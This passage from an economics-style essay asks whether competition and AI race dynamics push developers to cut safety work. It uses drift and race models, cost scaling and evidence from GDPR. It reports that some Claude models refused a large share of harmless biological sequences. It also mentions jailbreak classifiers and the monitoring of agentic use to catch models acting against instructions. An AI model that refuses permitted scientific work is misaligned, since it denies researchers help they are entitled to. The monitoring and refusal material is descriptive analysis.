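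Even slow copying changes the result when *β* is 1. Suppose that, besides doing its own research, the careful developer closes a fraction *k* of the gap to its rival each year by copying. The ratio between them then stops falling and settles at

*k / (k + r · τ)*

At Anthropic's recent rate of growth, *r* is about 1.5. If copying closes gaps at a rate of 50% a year, a developer with a *τ* of 5% settles at about 87% of its rival's size. If the copying rate is 10% a year, it settles at about 57%. Without copying, it would keep shrinking relative to its rival indefinitely. When *β* is above 1, copying at a fixed rate only delays this decline, because the leader's growth keeps speeding up and eventually exceeds what copying can offset.

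Gan examines the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capability. No lab can get ahead, so the labs stop competing and there is no penalty for going slowly. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls well short of this, because labs publish after a delay and keep some research private. Still, the best open-weight models trail the leading models by only a short time, which suggests that much of what the leading labs know reaches others.

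Copying helps whoever is behind, so it would hurt a careful developer in the lead. Its rivals would get some of the benefit of its research without paying for its safety work.

The effect of customers using several companies' models is less clear. It makes lock-in of Arthur's kind unlikely, because a customer who already has accounts with three developers can move its work in an afternoon. Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders on one index in August 2026, according to FutureSearch, and by November Google was back among the top three. A developer that falls behind can therefore recover its customers if it can pay for a better model. But these customers can also send each task to whichever model does it best, so a small gap in quality may lose a developer a large share of the work. Easy switching therefore makes current quality matter more, which hurts a careful developer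 if its safety budget leaves its model persistently a little worse.

Distillation also works only if the follower can query the leader's model. A leader could keep its strongest model from being copied by reserving it for internal use, and could still use it to speed up its own research. But it would earn nothing from selling that model, so it would need investors, or an older product that still sold well, to pay for the next one.

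## Does selection work when only a handful of firms compete?

Alchian imagined thousands of travelers picking roads at random, so somebody was bound to take the one with gas stations. With only five travelers and ten roads, there would be a 59% chance that nobody took it. Selection needs many varied competitors, and frontier AI has only three leaders and a few other companies some way behind. In a group that small, luck could determine which developers prevail, and a 5% cost gap might hardly matter.

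Biologists face the same problem with small populations. They call it drift when chance, rather than advantage, changes which types prevail. If a storm kills eight of the ten birds on an island, the two survivors may both have long beaks, even if long beaks didn't help them survive.

### The chance that one policy takes over

The standard way to compare drift with selection is a model that Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. Applied to firms, it describes a market with room for *N* developers of equal size, of which one is careful and the rest are not. Every so often a developer fails at random, and a newcomer takes its place by copying one of the existing developers. The newcomer is *r* times as likely to copy the careful one as any particular careless one. Sooner or later, all *N* developers have the same policy. The chance that it is the careful policy is

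*(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)*

If safety carries a 5% disadvantage, *r* is 0.95. With no disadvantage, the chance is 1/*N*, because every developer's policy is equally likely to be the one that spreads.

| Developers in the market | Careful policy takes over, 5% disadvantage | Careful policy takes over, no disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 33% |
| 5 | 18% | 20% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 1% |

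Each time the number of careful developers changes, there is a 48.7% chance that it rises and a 51.3% chance that it falls. In a market of five, the careful policy has to spread from one developer to all five before it disappears, which takes so few steps that the small bias has little time to add up. In a market of 100, it has to gain 99 more developers, and the bias almost always eliminates it first. A rule of thumb from genetics is that selection outweighs drift only if the disadvantage is larger than about 1/*N*, which is 20% for five firms and 1% for a hundred.

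This does little to help a careful developer. Among five firms, its policy dies out 82% of the time. Even if safety cost nothing, the policy would die out 80% of the time, because it started in only one of the five firms and drift can remove a careful firm as easily as a careless one.

The model leaves out a lot about real firms. Developers differ in size, and one with half the market doesn't vanish in a single step. When a developer fails, its rivals may divide up its customers, which reduces *N*. Managers also change their policies on purpose, as Penrose objected.

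The 5% disadvantage in the model is per replacement, not per year. Suppose a developer typically keeps its place for ten years, and the careful one loses 5% relative to its rivals each year. Then *r* is about 0.6, and the careful policy's chance of taking over a market of five falls from 18% to about 6%. Drift outweighs a small cost gap only if firms are replaced quickly, before the gap has time to add up.

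### How long luck can hide a cost gap

Developers usually gain and lose market share gradually, so it helps to include luck in the replicator equation too. *The distribution of long-term firm performance* (Wibbens, 2020) sets out the usual approach, in which the logarithm of a firm's size follows a steady trend with random shocks. We can treat the odds between the careful firm and its rival the same way. Suppose the logarithm of the careful firm's odds falls by *g* a year, where *g* is 0.05 or 0.25 for a 5% cost gap, depending on how strongly growth responds to margin. Luck moves this logarithm up or down by *σ* in a typical year.

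After *t* years, selection has cost the careful firm *g · t*. Good and bad years partly cancel, so luck has typically moved it by only *σ · √t*. The two are equal when

*t = (σ/g)²*

If *σ* is 0.5, a typical good year multiplies the careful firm's odds by 1.65, which raises its share of a two-firm market from 50% to 62%.

| Yearly loss (*g*) | Years until selection matches luck | Chance the careful firm is ahead after 5 years | After 20 years |
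|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 48% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 41% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 13% | 1% |

Someone who watched two such firms for five years would probably see that safety was a handicap if *g* were 0.25, but would learn almost nothing about it if *g* were 0.05.

The 100-year figure assumes that *σ* is 0.5. If *σ* is 0.25, the figure falls to 25 years. In *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a review of models based on luck, the management scholar Jerker Denrell and colleagues report that growth varies less in large firms than in small ones, which suggests a smaller *σ* for the biggest developers. However, they also report that very high and very low growth rates are much more common than a bell curve predicts.

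The formula also assumes that the effects of luck last, so a firm keeps what it gains in a good year until bad luck reverses it. If those effects instead fade within a year or so, they don't accumulate, and selection outweighs luck after about *σ/g* years. That is 10 years instead of 100 when *g* is 0.05, and two instead of four when *g* is 0.25.

### Luck in the records of firms

Luck can keep a firm ahead long enough to look like skill. Denrell argued in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2004) that some firms would probably stay more profitable than others for years even if all had started out identical. If the relative position of two equal firms moves up or down at random each year, there is a 35% chance that one of them is ahead at the end of every one of the first ten years, and only a 6% chance that each is ahead in five. Leads last because a firm that has fallen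 behind needs good luck to catch up, and it is no more likely than its rival to have any.

*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) looked for firms whose success lasted too long to be luck. It ranked American companies from 1965 to 2008 and compared their records with a random process in which a firm's rank next year depends only on its rank this year. This is a demanding comparison because, even in the random process, firms near the top tend to stay there for a while.

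An earlier version of the study, which the blog post *Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009) quotes, found that 45 of 856 companies with 11 years of data reached the top tenth in at least five years. Chance alone would have produced about 37, so most of the 45 could have been lucky. The published paper found more lasting winners than chance predicts, so luck doesn't explain everything, but it takes a very long record to tell which winners had more than luck.

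*Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great* (Raynor and Ahmed, 2013) estimates how many years of high performance it takes to make luck an unlikely explanation. For the probability of luck to fall below 10%, a company with ten years of data had to rank in the top tenth for return on assets in all ten, and a company with 45 years of data had to do so in 16. Only 174 of more than 25,000 companies passed, and another 170 passed a similar test for steady results a little below the top. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the market for chatbots is only four years old, and no developer could have passed such a test in it yet, whatever its safety policy.

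Increasing returns make a long record of success harder to interpret. *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (2012) argues that when success brings further success, firms that have led for longer can be less likely to have superior abilities. For example, a developer might get ahead by luck and then use the proceeds to buy more computing power.

Selection may still operate when only a few firms compete. Across thousands of firms, luck averages out, which is how the studies in Syverson's survey could find that productive firms are more likely to survive. Three or four frontier developers are too few for luck to average out, so it can decide the one outcome the market produces.

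### Changes of first place in late 2026

AI model rankings give a rough idea of how much noise there is. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. On November 18, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon was slightly better than Carbon, but Neon ranked only third, so Carbon had fallen from first to fourth or lower in three weeks.

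The research group Epoch AI found something similar with its own index. Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, which belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score on this index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead was worth about four months of ordinary progress. But eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. The timing of a single release can easily hide a delay like the 16 days that safety work adds in Gan's model.

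Part of the movement over the year comes from changes to the tests. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, the top score on the index dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor. In June, Artificial Analysis upgraded three of its tests, removed one and changed the weights, and it has since revised the index again. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes a gallery of the scores, warns that differences between versions may reflect the new tests as well as the new models.

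Rankings also favor developers that take risks. Denrell and colleagues explain in their review that when only the best result counts, the options with the most variable results are the most likely to come first. A developer that avoids risky training methods may therefore lead less often than its rivals, even if its models are just as good on average.

These changes of rank look more like the effect of luck that fades than of luck that lasts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of one another on version 4.0 of the index early in 2026, and the same three were at the top in November. If every lucky release had given a lasting advantage, one of them would probably have pulled away by now. Fading luck hides a steady cost gap for less time than lasting luck would, so the rankings are weaker evidence for drift than they seem. But whatever pulls developers back together, such as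 copying, would also help a careful developer catch up. Rank is also a poor measure of market share, since a customer with a yearlong contract doesn't leave because a model has slipped to third.

### Practices are more numerous than firms

Teams may be a better unit to count than firms, which the argument has counted so far. A large developer has many teams, and each decides how long to test a product, whom to consult and whether to delay a launch. Selection can act on these practices even if every company survives. Suppose the leading developers have 100 such teams between them, and each team copies the practices of teams whose launches went well. A safety practice that carries a 5% disadvantage and starts in one team then has a 0.03% chance of spreading to all the others, compared with 18% when the calculation counts firms.

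Luck also matters less when there are many teams to compare. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of teams, one team follows a careful practice and the other a careless one. If their luck is independent, it affects the average difference only a tenth as much as it affects the difference within a single pair, so selection outweighs luck after one year instead of 100. Being careful may also put a team at a larger disadvantage than it would a company. A month of extra testing might be trivial to a company but cost a team much of its bonus if that bonus depends on what the team launches that quarter.

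Managers have good reasons to copy quickly. Alchian lists several, including that they lack a clear criterion for a good decision and know they must do better than their competitors. Imitation also protects them from blame, because Alchian says people who depart from custom are seen as innovators only if they succeed, and as reckless if they fail. A manager who keeps a safety test that other companies have dropped, and then misses a launch date, will have to justify keeping it.

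But quick imitation can spread a practice that has no advantage. Denrell and colleagues describe a model by David Strang and Michael Macy in which firms copy whatever the most successful firm does, even though success is random. Common practices spread further because the top performer probably uses one. If four of five developers skip a test and luck alone decides which of the five comes first, there is an 80% chance that the winner skipped it. The fifth developer may then drop the test even if running it cost nothing. If four of the five run the test, imitation favors keeping it.

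The weakness of this reply is that managers, not the market, choose among teams directly, and they can use criteria other than sales. A chief executive can require every team to run the same safety test, or promote people who delay a launch for good reasons, so that no team gains by skipping safety work. Teams in one company also share models and budgets, so 100 teams don't provide 100 independent comparisons. The reply therefore seems right about safety work that companies leave to each team's discretion. It is much weaker for work that the leadership requires and pays for centrally, which will continue as long as the company can afford it and its leaders still want it.

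### When every developer pays

Selection also works only if firms differ. If every developer spends 5% of its revenue on safety, all their margins fall by five percentage points, and none gains an advantage over the others.

A market where every developer is careful stays that way only until one of them stops paying for safety work. In Moran's model, a single careless developer among four careful ones has a 22% chance that its policy takes over the market, barely more than the 20% it would have by luck. Among 100 firms, its chance would be 5%, against 1% by luck. If developers also switch policies on rare occasions, and are equally likely to switch in either direction, a market of five spends about 45% of the time with everyone careful and 55% with everyone careless, while a market of 100 is careful less than 1% of the time. In practice, it is probably easier to cut safety work than to build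 it up, so even the market of five would be careful less than 45% of the time.

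## Does the cost of safety shrink as a developer grows?

So far, the careful developer has paid 5% of its revenue for safety regardless of its size. Real safety costs don't all work that way. A team that studies whether models deceive people costs the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a billion, while a filter that checks every answer costs more with each answer. The burden on each unit sold is

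*F/Q + v*

Here *F* is the yearly safety cost that doesn't depend on sales, *Q* is the number of units sold in a year, and *v* is the safety cost of each extra unit. For an AI developer, a unit could be a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Fixed costs include research on making models do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities before release, and security against theft. Per-unit costs include monitoring, filters that run on every request, and the sales a developer loses when its model refuses harmless requests.

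Suppose two developers charge $10 per million tokens and spend half of that on computing. One has $80 billion in annual revenue and the other has $1 billion. Each spends $500 million a year on fixed safety work and runs a classifier, a model that sorts requests and answers into safe and unsafe, which adds 5% to its computing costs. The fixed work costs the large developer about six cents per $10 of sales, or 0.6% of its revenue, and costs the small one $5, or 50%. The classifier costs both of them 25 cents, or 2.5%.

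The large developer's cost gap is therefore about 3.1%. In the replicator equation with *a* equal to 1, a gap that size takes 22 years to halve the developer's odds against an equally large rival that does no safety work. The small developer would probably run out of money first. Above $20 billion in revenue, though, the classifier costs more than the fixed work, and no amount of growth brings the total below 2.5%.

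The $500 million is an assumption, because developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety.

Fixed costs may also rise as a developer grows. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. He thought the work would have taken similar effort on a model ten times larger or smaller. But he added that developers of larger models can justify larger alignment teams, and that more capable models will eventually need new methods. If *F* rose with the square root of revenue, the large developer would spend about $4.5 billion on fixed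 work. That is 5.6% of its revenue instead of 0.6%, but still far below the smaller developer's 50%.

The cost of safety probably depends more on a model's capability than on its developer's sales. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it judged that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and a new set of alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. A small company would need much the same protections for an equally capable model but could reasonably do less for a much weaker one, so the 50% burden applies mainly to small developers that try to reach the frontier.

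### How research made a classifier cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show that fixed spending can reduce per-unit costs. They guard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving information it would normally refuse. Researchers write rules for what is and isn't allowed, use a language model to generate examples of each, and train the classifiers on them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of their classifiers that was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They then wrote more rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points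 and the cost of running the model by 23.7%, a figure they estimated from a sample of Claude.ai requests, assuming an efficient setup.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the cost to 3.5% of the previous generation's. They first tried a classifier that reads the user's request and the model's answer together, which was harder to fool but cost 50% more than the old system. They then had a cheaper classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. Finally, they replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harm in the calculations the model already makes as it writes. They estimate that a probe on one medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of trials, the probe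 passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the new system on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The drop from 23.7% to 1% slightly overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive one. Still, 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, so most of the drop seems real. Some of it came from newer base models and better engineering, not from safety research.

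The improvement in refusals is less certain. The new system refused 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic compares with the earlier 0.38%. But Anthropic said in 2025 that the 0.38-point rise was not statistically significant in its sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older system, which would make the drop about a third.

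This kind of research is worth far more to a large developer. In the opening example, the large developer spends $40 billion a year on computing, so cutting a classifier's overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves it about $9.1 billion a year. If the research cost $200 million, the large developer would recover that in eight days, while the small developer, saving $114 million a year, would need 21 months. Per-unit costs may therefore also fall with size, because only large developers have a strong reason to reduce them.

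Per-unit safety costs can rise again as models take on riskier work. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring every outside use in which the model operates tools, to catch the model acting against its instructions, and reported a "significant compute cost." The roughly 1% overhead covers only defenses against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Refusals fall on particular customers

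Average refusal rates can hide a large cost to a few customers. *BioFirewall* (2026) proposes a way to screen genetic sequences that AI agents design, and includes tests of how often three Claude models refused to assess a sequence at all:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

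If one request in a thousand came from a biologist with a harmless sequence, Sonnet 5's refusals of those requests would add only 0.04 percentage points to the developer's overall refusal rate. But the biologists would have more than a third of those requests refused, which would give them good reason to use another company's model. A general-purpose developer might hardly notice losing them, but one that sells mostly to biology laboratories could lose much of its business.

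Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Much of the cost of safety therefore comes from models' poor ability to tell the two apart, which research can improve.

OpenAI may also have lost image-generation customers because of refusals. Leike notes that its DALL·E 2 launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and that more people adopted those two. He warns that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

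### What a month's delay costs

Safety work can also cost a developer time. If a new model would lead the market for six months and testing holds it back for one, the developer loses about a sixth of the profit from leading:

*cost of delay = profit from leading × (length of delay ÷ length of lead)*

The cost of a delay grows with the revenue at stake. If leading raises profit by 10% of revenue for six months, the developer with $80 billion in annual revenue would gain $4 billion from the lead. A month's delay would cost it about $670 million, more than its yearly budget for fixed safety work. The same delay would cost the developer with $1 billion in annual revenue about $8 million.

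| Yearly cost | Developer earning $80 billion | Developer earning $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety work | $500 million (0.6%) | $500 million (50%) |
| Classifier | $2 billion (2.5%) | $25 million (2.5%) |
| One month's delay | $670 million (0.8%) | $8 million (0.8%) |

Together these costs come to about 4% of the large developer's revenue and 53% of the small one's.

The formula assumes that the lead ends on a fixed date, for example when a rival releases a better model. If the rival is also running late, the delay costs much less. The cost also depends heavily on how long leads last. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months. But Gemini 4 Carbon lost first place on the Artificial Analysis index within three weeks, and a month's delay would have erased that lead. PitchBook also argues that customers who have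 built a model into their work don't leave when it loses its benchmark lead, so the profit from leading may last longer than the lead.

Delay hurts most when a model has little time to earn back what it cost. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) examined the finances of OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* and, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, found that the model's four-month life was too short to recover its research and development costs. Sevilla and colleagues have since revised some of their estimates. If the next model's release date is fixed, a one-month delay removes a quarter of a four-month model's earning time.

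Developers can shorten delays by investing in the process. Leike recalls that alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and that the company could later do the same job in three by reusing data and code. He doubts that the speedup would carry over to models capable enough to need different methods. A large developer can probably also run more of its tests at the same time, though this would take some extra staff and computing power.

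### What privacy law did to small firms

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives some evidence on how fixed costs affect firms of different sizes. Authorities began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, app developers had to ask permission before using customers' data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and let customers see, correct and erase it. Much of this work is a fixed cost, since software that erases a customer's records costs about as much to write for ten thousand customers as for ten million.

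Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, suggested that such a law might favor large firms because they have more resources for compliance and because business customers may prefer their better products. The researchers studied the vendors that websites use to show advertisements, load content and measure their audiences. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that websites' use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained relative to the rest.

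The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. A lasting fixed cost should have kept hurting small vendors, so part of the initial reaction was probably caution. But the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators scrutinized most. This suggests a rule gives large firms a lasting advantage mainly where somebody enforces it. The study measures websites' choice of vendors rather than compliance costs, so it can't separate the burden on small vendors from customers' belief that a large vendor was safer.

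Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a much larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them. In the quarters after it took effect, the number of new apps fell by half.

These figures are probably too high. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and left out a key variable, so some of the apps it counts as lost to the law may have disappeared for other reasons. The lack of a control group also weakens the figure for new apps. But even a smaller fall in entry would be a serious harm, because nobody sees the companies that were never started.

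### Who can afford to be careful

Small firms could not legally refuse to comply with GDPR, whereas most AI safety work is voluntary. An AI developer that earns $1 billion can usually drop that work and stay in business. High fixed costs are therefore more likely to make a small frontier developer drop safety work, or never start it, than to put the developer out of business.

Growth does little to reduce the burden of per-unit costs or delay, so large developers have more to fear from these than from fixed costs. An expensive monitor matters most to a developer whose customers compare prices closely, whatever its size. Developers are most tempted to avoid delay just before a release that would put them ahead of their competitors.

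Scale can thus protect safety but leave few firms to provide it. Suppose that no developer can afford to spend more than 5% of its revenue on fixed safety work. If that work costs $500 million a year, a careful developer needs at least $10 billion in revenue, so a market worth $200 billion a year can support at most 20 of them. If more capable models raise the cost to $5 billion, each developer needs $100 billion, and the market can support only two. Each of the two could pay for safety more easily than any of the 20 developers they replaced. But if a new chief executive at one of them cut its safety budget, the market would lose half its safety work.

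Sharing the fixed work would leave room in the market for more firms that are careful about safety. Leike argues that researchers should share progress on alignment freely, and Anthropic has published much of how its classifiers work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) goes further by offering a finished classifier that anyone can download. It judges whether a prompt is safe and names the policy it may violate. A small developer that adopts it pays to run it but avoids most of the research. Security is harder to share because each developer has to protect its own models and computers.

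## Do close rivals, leaders or laggards cut safety most?

A developer that can afford safety work may still cut it to win. One common intuition is that the temptation is strongest in a close race, where a little extra speed can decide who wins. Philippe Aghion and co-authors found a similar pattern for innovation in 2005: competition pushes firms that are level with their rivals to innovate, but can discourage firms that are far behind. Another is that the laggard has the least to lose from a gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites contest experiments in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win.

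Suppose two developers compete for a prize, such as leadership of the AI market, and one can gain a month by skipping some safety tests. In Gan's model, a month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. The table shows how much the month is worth to a laggard, a developer level with its rival, and a leader.

| Chance of winning before the cut | Gain from a month | Highest disaster risk worth taking, prize only | With a business to lose |
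|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 points | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 0.7 points | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Level developers gain the most from the month. But if a disaster destroys the prize and the developers care about nothing else, the laggard will accept the most risk, because it probably won't win the prize anyway. In the last column, each developer also has a business worth a third of the prize, which it keeps if it loses the race but not if there is a disaster. In that case, the level developers accept the most risk. The leader accepts the least risk in both cases.

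### When developers choose once

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each developer in their model has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a disaster leaves every developer with nothing. "Enmity" measures how much worse losing to a rival is than winning. If enmity is 0.5, losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth half as much as winning.

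Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while losing would be worth only 0.3, so it would cut its safety and win. The leader can prevent this by going down to 0.4. The laggard would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is already worth 0.2. In general,

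*leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity*

up to a maximum of 1. Here the chance of disaster is 60%, and if the two were level it would be 100%. The laggard picks an even lower safety level than the leader, but this does no harm because only the winner can cause a disaster.

If two developers' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% when enmity is 1 and 42% when it is 0.5. Armstrong and co-authors also found that the danger rises when developers know one another's capabilities, because those in a close race then know how much safety they have to give up to win.

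*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone. Better performance can make safety harder to achieve.

The effect of a wider gap between the leader and the laggard depends on how much harder safety becomes as models improve. If it becomes much harder, a wider gap can make the leader safer, because the leader no longer has to compete so hard. If it becomes only slightly harder, both developers are willing to be careful even in a close race, and a wider gap mainly forces the laggard to cut safety.

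The same relationship determines whether cheaper computing power makes AI safer. Suppose that safety and performance each rise with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that doubling performance cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster to a quarter. If both developers double the computing power they use for each, those odds fall by 29%. More expensive computing power would then make AI safer, because developers would cut performance by more than they cut safety.

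Jensen and colleagues also found that helping the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely. If that developer gets cheaper computing power, its rival falls behind and cuts safety, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Helping the less careful developer can work better, because the careful one gives up less safety when it is behind. An extremely large subsidy to either one makes a disaster very unlikely, since its rival can hardly compete. They solved the model numerically at many test points, so these patterns are not proven to hold in general.

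Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) modeled the effect of the number of developers rather than the gap between them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarizes the model, in which firms racing to build AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can make the race safer, because they have enough for both. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, since a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe.

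### When developers can watch and respond

Developers in real races make repeated choices as the race unfolds. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) modeled rivals that decide when to deploy a risky technology and can learn more by waiting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes their model as part security dilemma, in which each side weighs power against the risk of catastrophe, and part patent race, in which there is a reward for being first. Jensen and colleagues list it among the studies that found the gap between leader and laggard to be important for risk. In a follow-up by Stafford and Trager, the leader sometimes shares technology with the laggard in exchange for the laggard leaving the race. This exchange works only if the two are not too close, presumably because a developer that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give it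 up for the technology.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of that research. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, that its rival's full-speed progress lowers it by 10%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the disaster risk is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on how large this risk is:

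| Yearly disaster risk | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above 10% | Keeping pace with safety research |

The first threshold is 5% because two firms that slow to half speed together give up five percentage points of yearly profit growth. The second is 10% because a firm that slows down alone gives up ten points. Between these thresholds, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can make that happen alone.

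In the cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind always races, and the leader may pause to let it catch up. The laggard's speed adds no risk because risk depends only on the frontier. A leader that pauses for a rival that never slows down ends up worse off than if it had raced from the start, though sometimes only slightly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the loss is only 1.5%. But if safety research is far behind, the leader races too.

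Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can hide its new models until it deploys them, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. When the disaster risk is moderate, firms under such secrecy can keep pace with safety research only if the delay before deployment is short enough.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm can't restart once it has stopped. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race forever, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time. If news travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. If the firms trust each other too little, neither ever stops. With moderate trust, faster news can at first rule out an early stop, because a firm that expects to learn its rival's decision quickly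 has more reason to wait for it. If news travels faster still, an early stop becomes possible again.

### What makes level developers hurry

The developers in Gan's model start level, so the paper doesn't compare leaders with laggards, but it does separate the reasons developers hurry. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe for a developer to accept it, measured in cumulative hazard, the running total of each month's risk. With three competing developers, each would need a reduction of 8.3 percentage points. If the three decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

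Those 0.25 points come from discounting, since everybody prefers money sooner. Another 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest, because a month's head start takes some of the prize from rivals.

In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the three developers race and 6% when they set a common pace. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance would fall to 12%, so the contest for the prize seems to explain 91% of the difference. But if each developer first had to count all the risk it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and the contest would explain only the remaining 39% of the difference. The two estimates average 65%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that developers would put half of their computing power into research, so the contest's large role partly results from that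 choice.

Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors that more developers make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, two developers put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, which is all they have left after safety. The two papers differ on what happens when one developer holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors find that rivals should slow down if the commitment to hold back is credible. In Gan's model, two rivals always slow down in response to a little restraint, but three do so only if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's existing business, and four only if it is worth more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

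### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

The models give different results for laggards mainly because they differ in who can cause a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and co-authors, only the winner can, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk depends only on the most capable AI model, so a reckless laggard does little damage in either. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, any developer can cause a disaster, so a laggard that cuts safety endangers everybody.

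The kind of harm probably determines which AI developers' safety work matters most. The leader's matters most if the danger is that people lose control of a model more capable than any before it. But a trailing developer's model can help someone make a biological weapon as soon as it is good enough, even if the leader reached that level a year earlier with strong safeguards.

How much a developer cuts safety also depends on what it keeps if it loses, as the last column of the first table shows. A laggard with a profitable search engine or cloud business has more to lose in a disaster than one with only a failing AI product. This suggests that the most reckless developer would be a small company that is far behind and has little else to protect.

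### An experiment with 338 players

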